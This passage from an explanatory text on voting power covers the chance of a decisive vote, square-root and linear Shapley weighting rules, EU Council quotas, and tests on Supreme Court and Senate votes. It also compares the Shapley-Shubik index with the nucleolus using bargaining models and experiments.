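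The density at one half cannot be very small if both sides have a real chance of winning. Toby Ord gives a lower bound in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), assuming only that the distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Suppose the underdog wins with probability u. If the peak is on the favourite's side, the density rises across the underdog's half of the scale, so at one half it is at least as high as its average there, which is 2u. If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same argument gives an even higher bound. So if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each voter's chance of being decisive is at least about 0.2/n.

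All these figures are for switching a vote from one side to the other. Myatt notes that someone deciding whether to vote at all has half the chance of affecting the result, because a single extra vote can only make or break a tie.

The 1/n decline in the election results also points to swings across whole regions or nations, not just agreement within families or workplaces. Le Breton and colleagues derive the chance of being decisive under partial homogeneity, with a separate uniform p for each group that shares a standard. If the groups stay small as the electorate grows, the chance still falls as 1/√n. For an electorate made up entirely of couples, it is about 0.69/√n instead of 0.80/√n. If the number of groups is fixed, so that the groups grow with the electorate, the chance falls as 1/n.

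Results from large electorates cannot justify the homogeneity assumption for a board or a council, because a slight correlation between voters has much less effect in a small committee. If p is uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, the correlation between two voters is only 0.003, too small to detect in any committee's records. Among a million voters, it reduces the chance of being decisive from 1 in 1,250, the value for fair coins, to 1 in 100,000. Among 101 voters, the chance is 0.068, much closer to the 0.080 for fair coins than to the 0.0099 for p uniform between 0 and 1.

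### Fair weights for delegates

The difference between 1/n and 1/√n matters for bodies in which each delegate represents a constituency. A citizen's vote decides the final outcome when it is decisive within the constituency and the delegate's vote is decisive in the assembly. For all citizens to have equal influence, the product of these two probabilities must be the same in every constituency.

Penrose assumed that citizens vote like independent fair coins. A citizen's chance of being decisive within a constituency then falls with the square root of its population, so Penrose's square-root rule says that the delegate's Penrose-Banzhaf measure should rise with the square root of population. Under this rule, a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of four million. If the chance within the constituency is instead inversely proportional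 to population, the ratio should be 100 to 1. Gelman and colleagues estimate that the chance varies as population to the power −0.9, which would imply a ratio of about 63 to 1, but they hesitate to recommend such a rule and regard proportional weights as basically fair.

Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, derive a rule for the Shapley-Shubik index from a model in which decisions are not limited to yes or no. Each citizen has an ideal point on a scale, such as a preferred tax rate, and likes an alternative less the further it is from that point. The ideal point is the sum of a component shared by the whole constituency and an individual one. All components are independent, so opinions are correlated within constituencies but not between them. Each delegate adopts the median ideal point of their constituency. If the delegates' weights are added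 in order from one end of the scale, the assembly's decision is the position of the delegate whose weight takes the total past the quota.

No other policy can beat this delegate's position in a pairwise vote under simple majority rule, but there is less reason to call the delegate decisive under a higher quota. Kurz and colleagues then assume that the status quo lies far to one side and return to Shapley and Shubik's ranking of supporters by enthusiasm.

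A citizen of a constituency with n_i inhabitants is its median voter with probability exactly 1/n_i. The delegate's chance of being pivotal depends on the delegates' order along the scale. As the common components grow in importance, they alone determine this order. Since they all have the same distribution, every order becomes equally likely, and the delegate's chance of being pivotal approaches the Shapley-Shubik index. For all citizens to have equal influence, the delegates' indices must be proportional to population, which Kurz and colleagues call the linear Shapley rule.

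The correlation between citizens can be very weak. If a million citizens have normally distributed individual components with a standard deviation of 1, the median component has a standard deviation of only 0.00125. A common component with a standard deviation of 0.05, forty times as large, almost always determines the order of the delegates, yet it makes the correlation between two citizens only 0.0025.

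If there is no common component, large constituencies have an advantage, because their medians vary less and are more often in the middle. When all delegates have equal weight, the delegate of a constituency with four times the population is twice as likely to be the median delegate. To be four times as likely, that delegate needs only about twice the weight, which again gives a square-root rule under simple majority when there are many constituencies.

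Weights proportional to population don't necessarily give indices proportional to population. Suppose four constituencies have 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the population, and a proposal needs more than half of the weight. If the weights equal the population shares, the indices are 50% for the largest constituency and 16.7% for each of the others. Weights of 40, 25, 25 and 10 give indices of 41.7%, 25%, 25% and 8.3%, which are much closer to the population shares. An exact match may be impossible. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1968 that in an assembly with an odd number of equally large constituencies and one smaller one, the small constituency's delegate has either as much power as each of the others or none.

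Kurz and colleagues simulated the influence of individual citizens in the 28-member European Union under quotas of 50% and 74%. Citizens always came closer to equal influence when countries' weights were chosen to make the indices proportional to population than when the weights equalled population, and the difference was larger at the 74% quota.

Which rule a designer should use depends on whether a constitution may take account of shared national opinions. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) defends the assumption of uncorrelated citizens as a reasonable idealisation for a Council's future votes. Gelman and colleagues' reply to this kind of argument is that a model can treat all citizens alike and still let their votes be correlated. Kurz and colleagues think the assumption may suit a federation whose citizens often move between states, but they point out that nations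 have their own languages, traditions and experiences. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), which derives the same linear rule, says it is hard to tell which assumption gives better guidance in practice. For the EU, the evidence that large electorates swing together favours the linear rule.

### Changing the quotas in the Council of the European Union

Petróczy and Csató used the linear rule as their benchmark for the Council, where a proposal needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, which must together represent at least 65% of the population. They calculated exact Shapley-Shubik indices for every combination of a population quota from 51% to 80% and a requirement of 11 to 20 states. They left out the rule that at least four states must oppose a proposal to block it, because it affects only 21 of the 134 million possible sets of states.

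| Country | Population share | Index under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% |
| France | 15.16% | 13.60% |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% |
| Romania | 4.25% | 3.83% |
| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% |

Twenty states have an index above their population share, but only a quarter of the EU's people live in them. Poland's index is now well below its population share and would reach it under few of the alternatives. Either quota barely affects Romania and the Netherlands, which each have about 4% of the population.

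Petróczy and Csató also calculated the proportion of all sets of states that can pass a proposal, as a measure of the Council's ability to act.

| Population quota | States required | Winning sets | Largest relative loss of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (current) | 15 | 13.2% | – |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Spain, 1.98% |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Germany, 3.20% |

Lowering both quotas together thus makes winning sets much more common but barely changes the distribution of power. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed 60% for both criteria, which would require 17 states to vote in favour. This would reduce the share of sets that win to 8.4% and shift power towards the small states.

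However, the two calculations rest on different assumptions about the governments. The proportion of winning sets is the probability that a proposal passes if every government tosses a fair coin, whereas Petróczy and Csató justify the index by arguing that governments have similar preferences. If all governments vote yes with the same probability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a rough calculation gives a probability of passing of about 35% under the current rule and 43% with quotas of 57% and 13 states. The reform would still help the Council to act, but it would not more than double the number of proposals that pass.

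Their other justification for the index is the model of Kurz and colleagues, in which the delegates' positions are independent. Governments can still tend to vote alike under this model. In the earlier picture of merits and thresholds, each government has its own independent threshold, but a proposal of great merit exceeds nearly all of them. For p to be uniform, the proposals' merits must have the same distribution as the thresholds. That is a claim about the Council's agenda, and the population figures cannot support it.

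### Testing a small committee

A committee's voting record allows a direct test of the homogeneity assumption. The committee votes exactly as assumed if its votes are exchangeable and every number of "yes" votes is equally likely, because these two conditions determine the probability of every possible division.

If a committee of five has recorded 60 votes, homogeneity implies that each count of "yes" votes, from zero to five, should occur about ten times. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about three, so a count that occurs six or fourteen times is still consistent with the assumption. If the members tossed coins, only about four votes would be unanimous, compared with twenty under homogeneity, so the test can distinguish these two models even with a short record.

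Under the homogeneity assumption, the correlation between any two members' votes is 1/3, so they should agree in about 40 of the 60 votes, give or take seven. A pair that agrees 55 times and another that agrees 20 times would indicate factions. Each member should also be the lone dissenter equally often when the committee divides four to one. A committee can have equally frequent yes-vote counts and still fail this check if the same member always dissents.

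### The US Supreme Court and the Senate

For a court of nine judges, the two models make very different predictions.

| Division | Common standard, uniform p | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 8–1 | 20% | 3.5% |
| 7–2 | 20% | 14.1% |
| 6–3 | 20% | 32.8% |
| 5–4 | 20% | 49.2% |

Lee (2025), in *Collective contributions to polarized voting*, reports that 30% to 40% of the US Supreme Court's recorded votes since 1946 have been unanimous or had a single dissenter. The homogeneity assumption predicts 40%, and fair coins about 4%. But *CompLex* (2024), a review of research on legal systems, puts the share of unanimous decisions alone at about 50%, far more than either model predicts. The two figures cannot describe the same set of cases, so whether the Court's vote counts fit the homogeneity assumption depends on which cases are included.

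The identity of the dissenters is clearer evidence. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2012), in *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, predicted each justice's vote from those of the other eight in the same case. The votes were more predictable than they would be if the justices were independent, especially in five-to-four decisions. A justice who shares a standard with eight colleagues in agreement will probably join them, so predictability alone is not evidence against a common standard. But in a five-to-four decision, the colleagues of any justice in the majority are split four to four, so under the homogeneity assumption that justice's vote is a toss-up. If the vote is still predictable, there must be stable blocs. *CompLex* adds that fewer than 20% of decisions divide the Court along the obvious ideological lines, so two fixed blocs would not describe it well either.

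*Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court* (2013) models the votes of nine justices from their pairwise correlations, without assuming that these are equal. In its results, the most common voting patterns cluster around the two unanimous votes. A common standard with uniform p would also make unanimity the most common pattern, since each unanimous vote would have a probability of 1/10 and any particular five-to-four division a probability of 1/1,260. For the Court, the assumption gets the frequency of broad agreement roughly right but fails to predict who votes with whom.

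Votes in the US Senate depart further from the assumption. Lee analysed roll calls from 1971 to 2025, with about a thousand votes in each two-year Congress. Uniform p would make broad approval and broad rejection equally common. In the Congress of 1981 to 1983, 41% of votes had strong support from both parties and 13% met strong opposition from both. By 2021 to 2023, these shares had fallen to 27% and 3%. About half of votes in the later Congress fell close to an even split between the parties, whereas uniform p would produce between 45 and 55 votes in favour only 11% of the time.

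The correlations between senators also vary too much to fit a single common standard. Covariances within a party ranged from about zero to nearly one, and those between members of different parties were mostly positive in the earlier Congress and mostly negative in the later one. Partial homogeneity with one group per party would not solve the problem, because it requires equal correlations within a party and rules out negative ones between parties.

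In Lee's model, as in Straffin's, senators vote independently once the context of the vote is known. But in Lee's model the context has several dimensions, such as the issues that a bill combines, and senators can respond to them differently. One dimension affects all senators equally and accounts for consensus. With two more dimensions, the model closely reproduces both the winning margins and the pairwise covariances.

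### Proposals that never reach a vote

Lee attributes the growing polarisation in the Senate mainly to a decline in votes that bring out bipartisan coalitions. A change in the agenda can therefore change voting patterns even if senators' preferences stay the same. The same problem affects any test that uses recorded votes, since a chair can keep proposals off the record by withdrawing hopeless ones or settling easy ones informally.

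Even if p is uniform across all proposals that anyone might make, only some of them reach a vote, and this selection can have a large effect on the correlations between members' votes. If all members share p, the correlation between two members' votes is the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of p.

| Proposals that reach a vote | Average "yes" rate | Correlation between two members |
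|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Only those with p above 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Only those with p between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Only those with p below 0.2 or above 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In the third row, members who share a standard appear to vote independently because the chair brings only controversial proposals to a vote. An analyst who relied on the record would choose the Penrose-Banzhaf measure for this committee. That choice would be nearly correct for the recorded votes but wrong for the full range of proposals.

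The Supreme Court chooses most of the cases it hears, so its record reflects the justices' choice of cases as well as their opinions. In the EU, the European Commission drafts the proposals. Petróczy and Csató mention a model by Kleinowski (2024) that accounts for this role by excluding some sets of states, so not all sets are equally likely.

An analyst should therefore decide which proposals the probability is meant to cover. If it covers only those that reach a vote under the present agenda, the analyst can count how often each member was decisive in past votes, without assuming anything about p. The voting record is incomplete if the probability covers all the proposals members might have made, and the analyst then needs minutes of withdrawn items, drafts or the chair's account to judge what is missing. Even a long voting record may be a poor guide to how often a member will be decisive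 if the agenda-setting rules are about to change.

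## Reading the index as a share of a prize

Some votes only decide how to divide a fixed sum. Suppose the shareholders in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] have €1 million to divide, and any group with at least 51 votes can divide it as it likes. On the payoff reading, A's index of 0.45 means A can expect €450,000 on average.

Game theorists describe this situation as a transferable-utility (TU) game. The game gives each coalition S a worth v(S), which is the sum that its members can obtain and divide freely. Under a voting rule, v(S) is 1 if S wins and 0 if it loses, so a winning coalition controls the whole prize. The Shapley value of player i is

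φ_i(v) = sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)] over all sets S without i

The bracket is the amount that i adds to S. Under a voting rule, it is 1 if i turns S from losing to winning and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley value is the Shapley-Shubik index.

### Shapley's axioms

Shapley derived this formula from conditions that a division should meet, not from a model of how people bargain. Textbooks usually state four conditions, writing N for the set of all players:

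- Efficiency: φ_1(v) + ... + φ_n(v) = v(N). The members divide the whole prize and waste none of it.
- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v). Members with the same position under the rule expect the same share, however well they negotiate.
- Null player: if v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then φ_i(v) = 0. A dummy, such as Luxembourg in 1958, gets nothing.
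- Additivity: φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w). A member who takes part in dividing two prizes gets the same total whether the members treat them as one game or two.

Additivity is the hardest of these to accept for spoils, as [3; 2, 1, 1] illustrates. Suppose A, B and C have two prizes of 1 to divide. One needs the consent of A and B, and the other that of A and C. By symmetry, A gets half of each, or 1 in total.

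The two prizes can be replaced with one awarded under [3; 2, 1, 1] and another that needs the consent of all three players, without changing what any coalition can obtain: A and B can still obtain 1, A and C can obtain 1, and all three can obtain 2. Additivity therefore requires A's total to be 1 again. A gets 1/3 of the prize that needs everyone's consent, which leaves 2/3 for A under [3; 2, 1, 1]. By the same steps, B gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

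But A's bargaining position is not the same in the two cases. With the original prizes, A cannot replace B or C. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], A needs only one of them and can play them off against each other. Anyone who thinks that A should profit from this has to reject additivity. (The combined game is not a voting rule, since its total worth is 2, so an axiomatic account confined to voting rules needs a different condition.)

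### I-power and P-power

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two meanings of voting power. I-power is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. P-power (the P stands for "purse") is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winners. With I-power, voters want particular policies and vote on each bill's merits, whereas with P-power they bargain for office or money.

Felsenthal and Machover treat the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of P-power. They reject the random-order stories, so they think only the axioms can justify the index, and the axioms concern how a total is divided. The index is also purely relative, as a share of a prize must be. Felsenthal and Machover cite Shapley's remark about voting games that "the acquisition of power is the payoff" as evidence of what the index was meant to measure.

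They accept that Straffin's homogeneity assumption turns the same number into a measure of I-power, but object that it then depends on an assumption about the voters and so is no longer a priori. The classification is therefore compatible with Straffin's theorem, and it does not establish that the index correctly predicts shares of a prize. Laruelle and Valenciano object that treating a voting rule as a TU game produces a game without players, because the rule specifies which sets win but not who the voters are or what they want. Getting a payoff from the rule requires adding a prize and a way of bargaining.

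### What A could demand

Suppose someone proposes dividing the prize by the index under [3; 2, 1, 1], with 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A and B would receive 5/6 together, but they have enough votes to take everything. They could exclude C and give 3/4 to A and 1/4 to B, which is better for both. C could then offer A 4/5 and keep 1/5, which is better than nothing. B could offer A even more, and the bidding would continue until A had the whole prize.

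The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on in this way. Here, a division is in the core only if x_A + x_B ≥ 1 and x_A + x_C ≥ 1, where x stands for a member's share. Since the three shares add up to 1 and none is negative, B and C must both get zero, so the core contains only (1, 0, 0).

The core of [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] is empty because nobody has a veto, so for any division, some winning coalition can do better. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, still selects a division. A coalition's dissatisfaction is its worth minus what its members receive, and the nucleolus makes the largest dissatisfaction as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. When the core is not empty, the nucleolus lies in it.

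| Voter | Shapley-Shubik index | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| A in [3; 2, 1, 1] | 0.667 | 1 |
| B, C (each) | 0.167 | 0 |
| A in [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] | 0.450 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| C, D, E (each) | 0.117 | 0.125 |

So by this standard, the index gives A too little in the three-voter game and too much in the five-voter game. *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index* (Montero 2004) explains the difference by treating the shares as prices that members charge for joining a coalition. At the index's prices, A and B cost 0.65, while B and the three small shareholders cost 0.55. A is overpriced because the others can win for less without A. At nucleolus prices, every winning coalition with no votes to spare costs 0.625.

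Demand for the members can then balance. Suppose A and B win together 1/4 of the time, A wins with each of the three possible pairs of small shareholders 1/8 of the time, and the other four win without A the remaining 3/8 of the time. Every shareholder is in the winning coalition 5/8 of the time, so nobody has a reason to raise or lower a price.

The nucleolus can give nothing to voters who are not dummies. In the three-voter game, B and C get zero even though A cannot win without one of them. Felsenthal and Machover hold that a power index should be zero only for dummies. Montero replies that something useful can have a competitive price of zero if there is too much of it.

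The index and the nucleolus can also differ on whether a rule change benefits a member. Raising the quota from [6; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] to [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] gives the largest member a veto, but its index falls from 0.60 to 0.55 because the member with three votes becomes much harder to replace and its index rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Under the nucleolus, the largest member's share rises from 3/7 to the whole prize.

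### Bargaining that yields 2/3

For A to get only 2/3 in [3; 2, 1, 1], something must stop B and C from underbidding each other. If they always negotiated as one, A would face a single partner with a veto and could expect half the prize. If they competed without restraint, A would get all of it. A's expected share would be 2/3 if B and C negotiated as one two times out of three and competed without restraint the rest of the time. The random-order story limits competition differently, by giving the pivotal voter the whole prize. In the order A, B, C, B takes everything, and A cannot turn to C instead.

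Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano offer a more realistic account. In *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, the members look for an agreement that everyone can support, but they negotiate "in the shadow of the voting rule" because any winning coalition could enforce an agreement. Their *Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory* adapts John Nash's model of bargaining by replacing its requirement of unanimous consent with a voting rule.

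Nash's solution for equally strong bargainers is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. If some are stronger, each gain is first raised to a power that represents that person's bargaining strength. The index can supply these exponents. With a prize of 1 under [3; 2, 1, 1], the members then maximise

x_A^(2/3) × x_B^(1/6) × x_C^(1/6)

and the solution is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. If they bargain over something other than money, the exponents stay the same but the gains need not be in these proportions. The index is then a measure of bargaining strength, and it equals a share only when the prize is freely divisible.

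This does not explain how bargaining would produce such strengths. Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Noncooperative foundations of bargaining power in committees and the Shapley-Shubik index*, model various bargaining protocols and obtain the index, as well as other power indices, in limiting cases. Napel finds it less natural that the voting rule in such protocols affects only who makes the next proposal, while acceptance needs unanimity.

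A simple version shows how they work. A random draw selects member i as proposer with probability p_i. The proposer suggests a division, and if everyone accepts it, the bargaining ends. If anyone refuses, the talks continue with probability r and a new draw takes place. Otherwise they break down and nobody gets anything. Write y_i for i's expected share at the start. A member will accept r × y_i, which is what refusing is worth, so a proposer offers the others exactly that and keeps the rest:

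y_i = p_i × [1 − r(1 − y_i)] + (1 − p_i) × r × y_i

This simplifies to y_i = p_i. Each member's expected share equals the probability of being the proposer.

The expected shares equal the index if the members are ordered at random and the pivotal member proposes. Under [3; 2, 1, 1], A then proposes with probability 2/3. If r = 0.9, A keeps 0.70 when it proposes and receives 0.60 when it doesn't, for an average of 2/3. As r approaches 1, the advantage of proposing disappears and both amounts approach 2/3.

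The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that A and B cannot use their votes to overrule C, although the rule allows it. This may suit a committee with a strong custom of consensus, in which voting strength affects whose draft the members discuss. The second is that the pivotal member proposes. If members proposed in proportion to their votes, A would get 1/2, and if they were equally likely to propose, A would get 1/3. Each member's share equals their probability of proposing, so the case for the index depends on why the pivotal member should propose. Laruelle and Valenciano (2009), in *Cooperative bargaining foundations of the Shapley-Shubik index*, look for a justification in further axioms.

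Other bargaining models that lead to the Shapley value do not avoid the difficulty. Montero considers Faruk Gul's 1989 model the most natural, but it requires any two players to gain by merging. Voting rules do not guarantee this. Under unanimity among three members, two who merge reduce their combined index from 2/3 to 1/2. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's 1996 model requires everyone to accept a proposal. Montero finds this paradoxical, because people usually defend the Shapley value as a forecast for games in which some players may be left out.

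### When a winning coalition can accept

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the leading model of legislative bargaining in 1989. A randomly chosen member proposes a division of the prize, and the members vote on it under the voting rule. If the proposal fails, a new proposer is drawn at random, and the game continues until a proposal passes. A proposer needs only enough votes to win, so they share the prize with the partners who can provide those votes for the smallest total share, and the other members get nothing.

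Under [3; 2, 1, 1], a proposal by B or C must give A at least what A would expect from continuing, which is y_A. When A proposes, A buys only one other vote, at a price of y_B, and keeps the rest. If A proposes with probability θ, then

y_A = θ(1 − y_B) + (1 − θ)y_A

When θ is above zero, this gives y_A = 1 − y_B. The three shares must also add up to 1, and B and C have equal shares, so y_A = 1 − 2y_B. Both equations hold only if y_B = 0 and y_A = 1. A therefore gets everything even if A rarely proposes, and Montero concludes that no choice of proposer probabilities leads to the index. Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, likewise finds that when one member has a veto, members without one earn nothing in any equilibrium.

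Montero also proves that, under any rule that never lets two separate coalitions win at once, the expected shares equal the nucleolus whenever the probabilities of proposing equal it. In the five-voter example, A would propose 3/8 of the time and expect 3/8 of the prize. To produce the nucleolus, the bargaining model therefore needs it as an input, much as the consensus protocol needs the index.

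The Baron-Ferejohn model often still produces the nucleolus when the proposal probabilities change. Under [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], the nucleolus is 2/5 for the large member and 1/5 for each of the others, and the model produces it whenever the large member proposes at most half the time. The index is 1/2 and 1/6, and the model produces that only if the large member proposes exactly 3/5 of the time. If members expect their index values, a small proposer needs to give two other small members 1/3 in total, but would have to give the large member 1/2, so nobody invites the large member into a coalition. The large member earns something only when it proposes, and then keeps 5/6, which averages 3/5 × 5/6 = 1/2.

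The nucleolus has better theoretical support than the Shapley-Shubik index if a simple majority can impose a division and leave outsiders with nothing, but the index has more support when members insist on consensus. There is also some evidence on how people actually divide a prize, which is a separate question.

### The EU budget

*Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015) uses 575 annual observations of member states' shares of EU spending from 1976 to 2012. It regresses these shares on a country's power in the Council, its share of the Union's agricultural production and its income per head relative to the EU. It measures power first by the Shapley-Shubik index and then by the nucleolus. A second set of regressions uses budget shares adjusted for the British rebate and similar compensation.

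| Budget shares | Measure of power | Coefficient on power | Variation explained | The same, allowing for enlargements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Index | 0.545 | 88% | 88% |
| Unadjusted | Nucleolus | 0.221 | 84% | 87% |
| Adjusted | Index | 0.768 | 87% | 88% |
| Adjusted | Nucleolus | 0.324 | 81% | 87% |

A coefficient of 0.545 means that a country whose index was ten percentage points higher received a share of the budget about 5.5 points larger, if agriculture and income were the same. Agriculture also had a clear effect in all four cases. If a country's index were exactly its expected share of the budget and nothing else mattered, agriculture would have no effect and the coefficient would be 1.

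The index fits slightly better than the nucleolus in these simple regressions. In models designed for data on shares, the two perform almost equally well, except that the nucleolus does better in the most refined model of adjusted shares. Napel writes that the study confirmed the nucleolus as an indicator of power over the division of a surplus, but the results are too mixed to support that claim.

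The coefficients are also weaker evidence about bargaining than they seem. The regressions do not control for population, and more populous countries have both a higher index and more potential recipients of EU money, so some of the apparent effect of power may be an effect of size. The study also covers only votes in the Council, although the European Parliament takes part in adopting the budget.

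### Laboratory bargaining

An experiment can fix the prize and vary only the rule. Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, had 160 students at the University of Nottingham divide 120 points in groups of three or four. Each student played ten rounds, in changing groups and roles, and earned money for the points they won. Anyone could make or replace a proposal at any time, and the first proposal to attract enough votes took effect.

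The experiment compared three rules. One of them, [5; 3, 2, 2], has the same winning sets as [3; 2, 1, 1] and gives the member with three votes a veto. Lowering the quota to four makes all three members equal, and adding a member with one vote while keeping the quota at five removes the veto.

| Rule and member | Index | Nucleolus | Average earnings, all rounds | Last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
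| [5; 3, 2, 2]: 3 votes | 80 | 120 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| 2 votes (each) | 20 | 0 | 19.7 | 14.4 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2]: 3 votes | 40 | 40 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| 2 votes (each) | 40 | 40 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]: 3 votes | 50 | 40 | 59.7 | 68.9 |
| 2 votes (each) | 30 | 40 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| 1 vote | 10 | 0 | 5.6 | 0.9 |

The veto player averaged 80.6 points over all ten rounds, close to the 80 that the index predicts, but earnings rose as the students gained experience. A veto player who formed a coalition with just one other member took 77 points on average in the first round and 98 in the last. Earnings levelled off at about 91, roughly a quarter of the way from the index's prediction to the core's.

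The students did not reach the index by consensus either. In 77% of the games with a veto player, the veto player and one other member won and excluded the third. This resembles the Baron-Ferejohn account of who gets paid, but the veto player took much less than it predicts.

When the group grew to four, neither measure predicted the earnings well. The member with three votes earned more than either measure predicted, while the new member earned almost nothing, as the nucleolus predicts.

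The index did better at predicting the direction of change. When a fourth member joined the group of three equals and the quota rose from four to five, the index of the member with three votes rose from 40 to 50 points, while the nucleolus stayed at 40. That member's actual earnings rose from 46.2 to 59.7. But *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) showed that the Baron-Ferejohn model also predicts a rise, from 40 to 44.75, if all members are equally likely to propose.

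Drouvelis and colleagues tested this with another 160 students, using the Baron-Ferejohn procedure with at most 20 proposals. They calculated the prediction for the veto player by working backwards from the last round. The final proposer can keep all 120 points, so each player expects 40 before the final proposer is drawn. One round earlier, the veto player expects about 53, because the other two need the veto player's vote and compete to supply the one vote the veto player needs. Repeating the calculation back to the first round gives the veto player 118 points and the other two one each. In the experiment, adding a member changed average earnings in the predicted directions.

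Real bargaining also depends on factors that the index omits by design. *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining* reports strong evidence that people's nominal votes affect bargaining even when their real power is the same. *Veto power in committees* finds that a veto makes the power to propose more valuable, and that members without a veto are more willing to compromise than those with one. Since the index does not account for who proposes, it can at best be an average over possible proposers.

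### Public goods, secret votes and abstention

Most votes do not divide a prize. A clean-air law or a declaration of war affects everyone, including those who voted against it. Felsenthal and Machover consider this the most important objection to treating voting power as a share in a total. The objection rules out reading the index as a literal payoff in such votes, because the winners have no fixed sum to keep for themselves.

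Defenders can reply that members also bargain over public goods. A government may support a law in return for an exemption, or for help with another bill. Nash's model can represent such agreements without a divisible prize, and the index may then describe bargaining strength. But a member's gain depends on the available policies and how much the member likes them, so an index of 0.45 no longer means that a seat is worth 45% of the benefits.

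Votes can also have a price when the outcome is a public good. In *The Market Value of Votes*, Montero, Possajennikov and Sefton (2011) study two lobbyists with equal budgets who pay legislators for their support. The expected share of a lobbyist's budget that goes to a legislator is a form of P-power. Power can then still be read as a private payoff, but that payoff depends on competition between the lobbyists, and there is no general reason for it to equal the Shapley-Shubik index.

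If A promises B money for a "yes" in a secret ballot, no one else can check how B voted. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that P-power makes no sense in such a vote, because it presupposes binding agreements and the winners must know who is entitled to a share.

This is right about promises made outside the proposal, but a proposal can itself specify who gets what. If a proposal that gives B €200,000 passes, B receives the money however B voted, but B still has a reason to vote for it if rejection would probably bring less. The Baron-Ferejohn procedure works this way and needs no binding promises. Secret voting therefore rules out P-power where members must reward each other later, but not in a committee that votes on complete divisions of a budget.

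The TU game also cannot represent abstention as a separate choice. The worth v(S) depends only on who is in the coalition S, and each member is either in or out. This does not matter if abstaining has the same effect as voting "no". If its effect differs from both "yes" and "no", as it does for permanent members of the UN Security Council, a member could sell an abstention for less than a "yes", and describing that bargain would require a game with three options.

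A related difficulty arises when two separate coalitions can both win. Under [2; 1, 1, 1, 1], for example, A and B can pass one proposal while C and D pass another. The TU game then assigns each pair the whole prize, although there is only one. Napel mentions real rules of this kind, in parliaments where less than a majority can set up a committee of inquiry. Such a group has real power, but not a claim on a fixed sum.

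The payoff reading has a good answer to the complaint that the index gives the same values under majority rule and unanimity in a committee of three. The prize is the same under both rules and the members have equal positions, so each should expect a third of it if they reach agreement. This answer applies only to shares of a prize, and it assumes that agreement is no less likely under unanimity.

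### The Mediterranean bloc

Reading a number as money rather than as a probability can reverse the advice one draws from it. In a 1999 debate about power indices in the EU, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis used figures that Jan-Erik Lane and Reinert Mæland had published for the 15-member Council. The normalised Penrose-Banzhaf values of four Mediterranean governments were 0.112, 0.092, 0.059 and 0.059, which sum to 0.322 (Garrett and Tsebelis gave 0.332). If the four always voted as a bloc, its normalised value would be only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc if they lost power by doing so, and took this as an argument against the indices.

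If the values were expected shares of a prize, the argument would be sound. Out of €100 million, the four governments could expect a total of €32.2 million if they voted separately, but only €24.7 million as a bloc. However they divided the smaller sum, at least one of them would be worse off. They would have no reason to merge unless the bloc brought some other benefit.

But the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is a probability of being decisive, and the published figures were normalised. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the bloc would be decisive with probability 0.355, while the four separate probabilities add up to 0.325. The bloc's share falls because the other governments are also decisive more often. The figures imply that the total of all 15 governments' probabilities rises from about 1.01 to about 1.44 when the bloc forms, and the other eleven governments' part of it from about 0.68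 to 1.08. If the four care about influencing decisions, the bloc's smaller share is no loss to them.

Even comparing 0.355 with 0.325 needs care, because 0.325 is the average number of decisive governments among the four, not the chance that at least one of them is decisive. Felsenthal and Machover therefore doubt that the sum can measure the group's total influence.

The unanimity committee of three shows how a share can fall without any change in decisions. Suppose that B and C merge but agree that the bloc will vote "yes" only if both of them want to. The committee then passes the same proposals as before, but B and C's combined index falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as does their combined normalised Penrose-Banzhaf value. If the members are dividing a prize, this fall could be a real loss, because A would now share the prize with one negotiating partner instead of two. B and C lose nothing, however,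 when the committee votes on a bill that none of them can divide.

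## Reading the index as the a priori value of a seat

A shareholders' agreement can fix the voting rule years before anyone knows who will own the shares or what they will vote on. Someone offered a seat at that stage cannot estimate how often the other members will agree, and may not foresee any prize, but can still prefer one seat to another. Read as an a priori value, the Shapley-Shubik index measures the strength of this preference.

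### Seats as prizes in a lottery

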